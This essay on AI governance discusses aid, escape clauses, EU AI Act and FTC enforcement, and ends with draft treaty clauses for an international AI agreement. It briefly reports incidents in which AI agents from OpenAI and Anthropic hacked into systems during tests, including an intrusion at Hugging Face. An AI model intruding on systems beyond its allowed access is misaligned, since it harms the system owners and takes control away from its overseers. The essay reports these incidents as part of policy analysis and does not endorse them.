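The fund succeeded partly because substitutes for most of the chemicals were available and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. We can't tell how many countries would have complied with less money. Illegal production of CFC-11 later started in China even though the country had been paid to close its CFC production.

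When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, whose governments had little money to secure or destroy them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored an American programme that paid for the work. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had transferred all their warheads to Russia. The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads over two decades.

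Before a country could receive the aid, the president had to certify, among other things, that it was committed to putting substantial resources of its own into the work and to complying with arms control agreements. In 2002 the Bush administration did not certify Russia because of doubts about its chemical and biological weapons, and new projects stalled until Congress allowed a waiver. The requirement was a safeguard, but it delayed work that also made Americans safer, which is the harm that wrongly withholding help can do.

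The United States wasted roughly $100 million of this aid on a Russian plant to dispose of liquid rocket fuel. American officials had not obtained a firm commitment that Russia would deliver the fuel, and they later learned that Russia had used the fuel for space launches. Ukraine gave up its warheads in return for reactor fuel and security assurances as well as aid. Russia broke those assurances when it invaded in 2014, and by then Ukraine could not reverse its part of the bargain. Parties to a reciprocal AI agreement should therefore exchange restraint in small steps where they can.

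### When aid rewards failure

If others pay to close every gap in compliance, a party has a reason to create gaps. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories could earn valuable credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Some plants appear to have produced more of the gas to earn credits for destroying it.

The Multilateral Fund guarded against this by refusing to pay to convert factory capacity installed after a cut-off date in July 1995. An AI fund could pay only for shortages that existed when a party joined. It could also require recipients to cover part of the cost, and let parties that had already built a testing institute apply for support, so that they didn't lose out by acting early. A government that dismissed its engineers after joining would get no money to replace them, although other parties might still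 lend it testers if a dangerous model were about to be released.

Leading AI companies should rarely qualify for financial help, but they may need other kinds, such as classified warnings about foreign hackers, which only a government can give.

### Escape clauses

A party that is able to comply and acting in good faith may still fail to do so, because circumstances have made a reasonable promise unreasonable for a time. An escape clause lets a party lawfully suspend a duty under set conditions. World trade rules, for example, allow a country to raise tariffs temporarily if a surge of imports seriously injures an industry. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that a party gives something up when it uses one. Otherwise, parties will use them whenever a promise is inconvenient.

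Governments also abuse these clauses. The United States invoked this one in 2002 to impose steel tariffs of up to 30 percent. A World Trade Organization ruling against it and a credible threat of European Union retaliation led it to end the tariffs early, in December 2003.

An AI agreement might let a government use a model before testing is complete if, say, it needed the model to repair hospital computers during an attack. The government would give notice, limit who could use the model, and finish the tests within a few weeks. This exception should never allow a party to publish a model's weights early, since that can't be undone.

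Anthropic's current policy on pausing is somewhat like an escape clause, because the company does not have to delay development if it thinks a rival is ahead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether that condition is met. Other companies would have more reason to trust such a clause if an outside body had to confirm the facts and the exemption expired after a few months.

### How the EU has used its new powers

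The European Union already has legally binding, escalating enforcement measures for companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The providers' duties had already applied for a year before that. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision during that year as very cooperative.

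The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and outside evaluations. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company loses little by ignoring an offer to talk, and doing so suggests that it gives the matter low priority, so it was sensible to escalate to formal requests with those companies first. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

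The Commission faces a harder case in the intrusions by AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter the first test of the rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. They happened during the companies' own tests, whereas the Act regulates models on the EU market, so the dispute may reflect real ambiguity.

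In November the Commission was still gathering facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The last answer could reveal the most about willingness, because a company that knew of a weakness and changed nothing would have little excuse.

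In a letter, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market (Uuk). A fine would be premature while the facts and the law are unclear. But the Commission does not appear to have set a date for moving from questions to a decision, and a company could tolerate an open-ended inquiry without changing its conduct. The letter also asks the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims, since the most demanding duties rest largely on what companies declare. Without that capacity, a regulator can't tell when to impose stronger measures.

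Fines are also capped. A company with annual turnover of €100 billion could be fined at most €3 billion for breaking these rules. If it expected a 10 percent chance of being fined that much, the expected cost would be €300 million, and it might gain more than that by launching a major model a month early. The power to remove a model from the market is therefore the stronger deterrent, if companies believe the Commission would use it.

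### The White House commitment and the FTC

The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies on audits more than penalties. It is voluntary, so breaking it would not by itself be illegal. Each of the six companies promises internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

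On 3 December, the White House published the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an auditor and announces a timeline for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

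A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a clear target. None of the six companies could plausibly blame a lack of money, though they may all be competing for the same few qualified auditors. But Stan notes that the commitment sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It also names no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow audit. The remedy is a clearer rule on what an audit must cover and when the results are due.

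The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, asks who would decide whether controls are "robust" and what sanctions would follow if they weren't. It also expects the audits to help courts distinguish recklessness from a true accident, which is much like telling unwillingness from inability.

The FTC might supply the missing penalties. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could treat a broken safety promise the same way, including one that an American company made at Seoul, if the promise misled consumers. An FTC investigation into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, became public one day after the companies signed the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers,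 according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). No public evidence suggests that the agency is enforcing the accord.

In deception cases the FTC often begins with an order and seeks large penalties only if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. This staged response took seven years, which is far too long for frontier AI.

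Politics may also hold the agency back. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration told the FTC to avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", although the agency still pursues false claims about AI products (Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). Ferguson sits on the White House task force that agreed the December dates with the companies. Duball noticed that Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Private lawsuits could also lead to penalties, and OpenAI already faces one over its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face.

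### Who could penalise a leading AI power?

No international body could easily punish the United States or China. Both can veto measures in the UN Security Council. Yang counts only two times the council authorised economic sanctions before 1990, against Rhodesia and South Africa. States can also retaliate on their own, but Yang argues that only powerful ones can do this effectively, because the target may strike back.

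Even penalties against companies can provoke their home government. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission may therefore hesitate longer over an AI fine, whatever the evidence.

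The United States and China can hurt each other economically. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and in 2025 China's limits on rare earth exports helped bring about a trade truce. But governments already use these measures in wider disputes, so the target would probably see a safety sanction as one more move in the trade war. Other states might have more influence together than alone. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and the EU is a large market. Acting together would be expensive for them, and some depend on the United States for their defence.

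An agreement between the leading powers will therefore depend mainly on each wanting the other's restraint. The natural penalty for a violation is to abandon one's own restraint, but this is also the most dangerous penalty. The parties could agree in advance to suspend commercial benefits first, and to continue testing and incident reporting throughout a dispute. Courts, legislatures and voters can also make a government keep its commitments, though much more easily in the United States than in China.

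### Lending expertise without spreading danger

Existing aid for AI mostly serves aims other than compliance. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity building in July 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund with a target of $3 billion. Both mainly aim to help developing countries use and benefit from AI, and neither would by itself enable a government to test a frontier model.

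The international network of AI institutes is closer to what such a government needs. In 2025 several of its members, including Kenya, tested models together in ten languages. The British institute has published its testing software for anyone to use. Both efforts share methods at low cost, but a small institute still needs staff, computing power and access to the models.

Aid of this kind can also spread dangerous abilities. India built its first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Someone who learns to test whether a model can break into computers also learns how to make it do so. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could reveal which steps are hardest and which questions get past the model's safeguards.

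Donors can reduce the risk by choosing what they share. Help with drafting laws or handling incident reports is fairly safe. For dangerous tests, visiting staff could work in a secure facility run by several countries and take home the results, but not the test questions or the model. Recipients would then depend on others, which some governments will dislike, and the host could withhold access in a dispute. This arrangement still seems better for the most dangerous subjects, while donors can share ordinary testing skills freely.

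### Model clauses for an AI agreement

The clauses below are for a binding treaty between states, each of which would pass laws to make its companies comply. Even without a treaty, voluntary commitments could include the clauses on interpretation, reporting, help and review. The time limits and percentages are illustrative.

1. **Start.** The treaty takes effect when states that host 80 percent of the world's advanced AI computing power have joined, including the United States and China.
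2. **Interpretation.** A technical panel answers questions about the rules within 14 days. A party that follows the answer in good faith is not in breach.
3. **Reporting.** A party that expects to miss a duty says so within seven days and states what it lacks. The panel records every missed duty, whatever the reason.
4. **Immediate safety.** If the failure leaves a dangerous model untested, the party prevents its release or further use for up to 60 days while the panel investigates. This is not a penalty.
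5. **Help.** Within 30 days, the party and the panel agree on a plan with dated steps. A common fund pays in instalments for what the party lacks, but not for shortages it created after joining.
6. **Review.** After 90 days, reviewers check progress with evidence the party does not control. The party may reply before the panel publishes its findings.
7. **Penalties.** If the party has missed steps within its power without good reason, it loses its vote and its commercial benefits under the treaty. If it still fails to act after another 30 days, the other parties close their markets to the models concerned. Penalties end when the party complies.
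8. **Escape.** In an emergency, a party may suspend a testing duty for up to 30 days if it gives notice, restricts use of the model and accepts a review afterwards. It may not release the model's weights during that time.
9. **Limits on retaliation.** No party may respond to a breach by suspending its own safety tests, security measures or incident reports.
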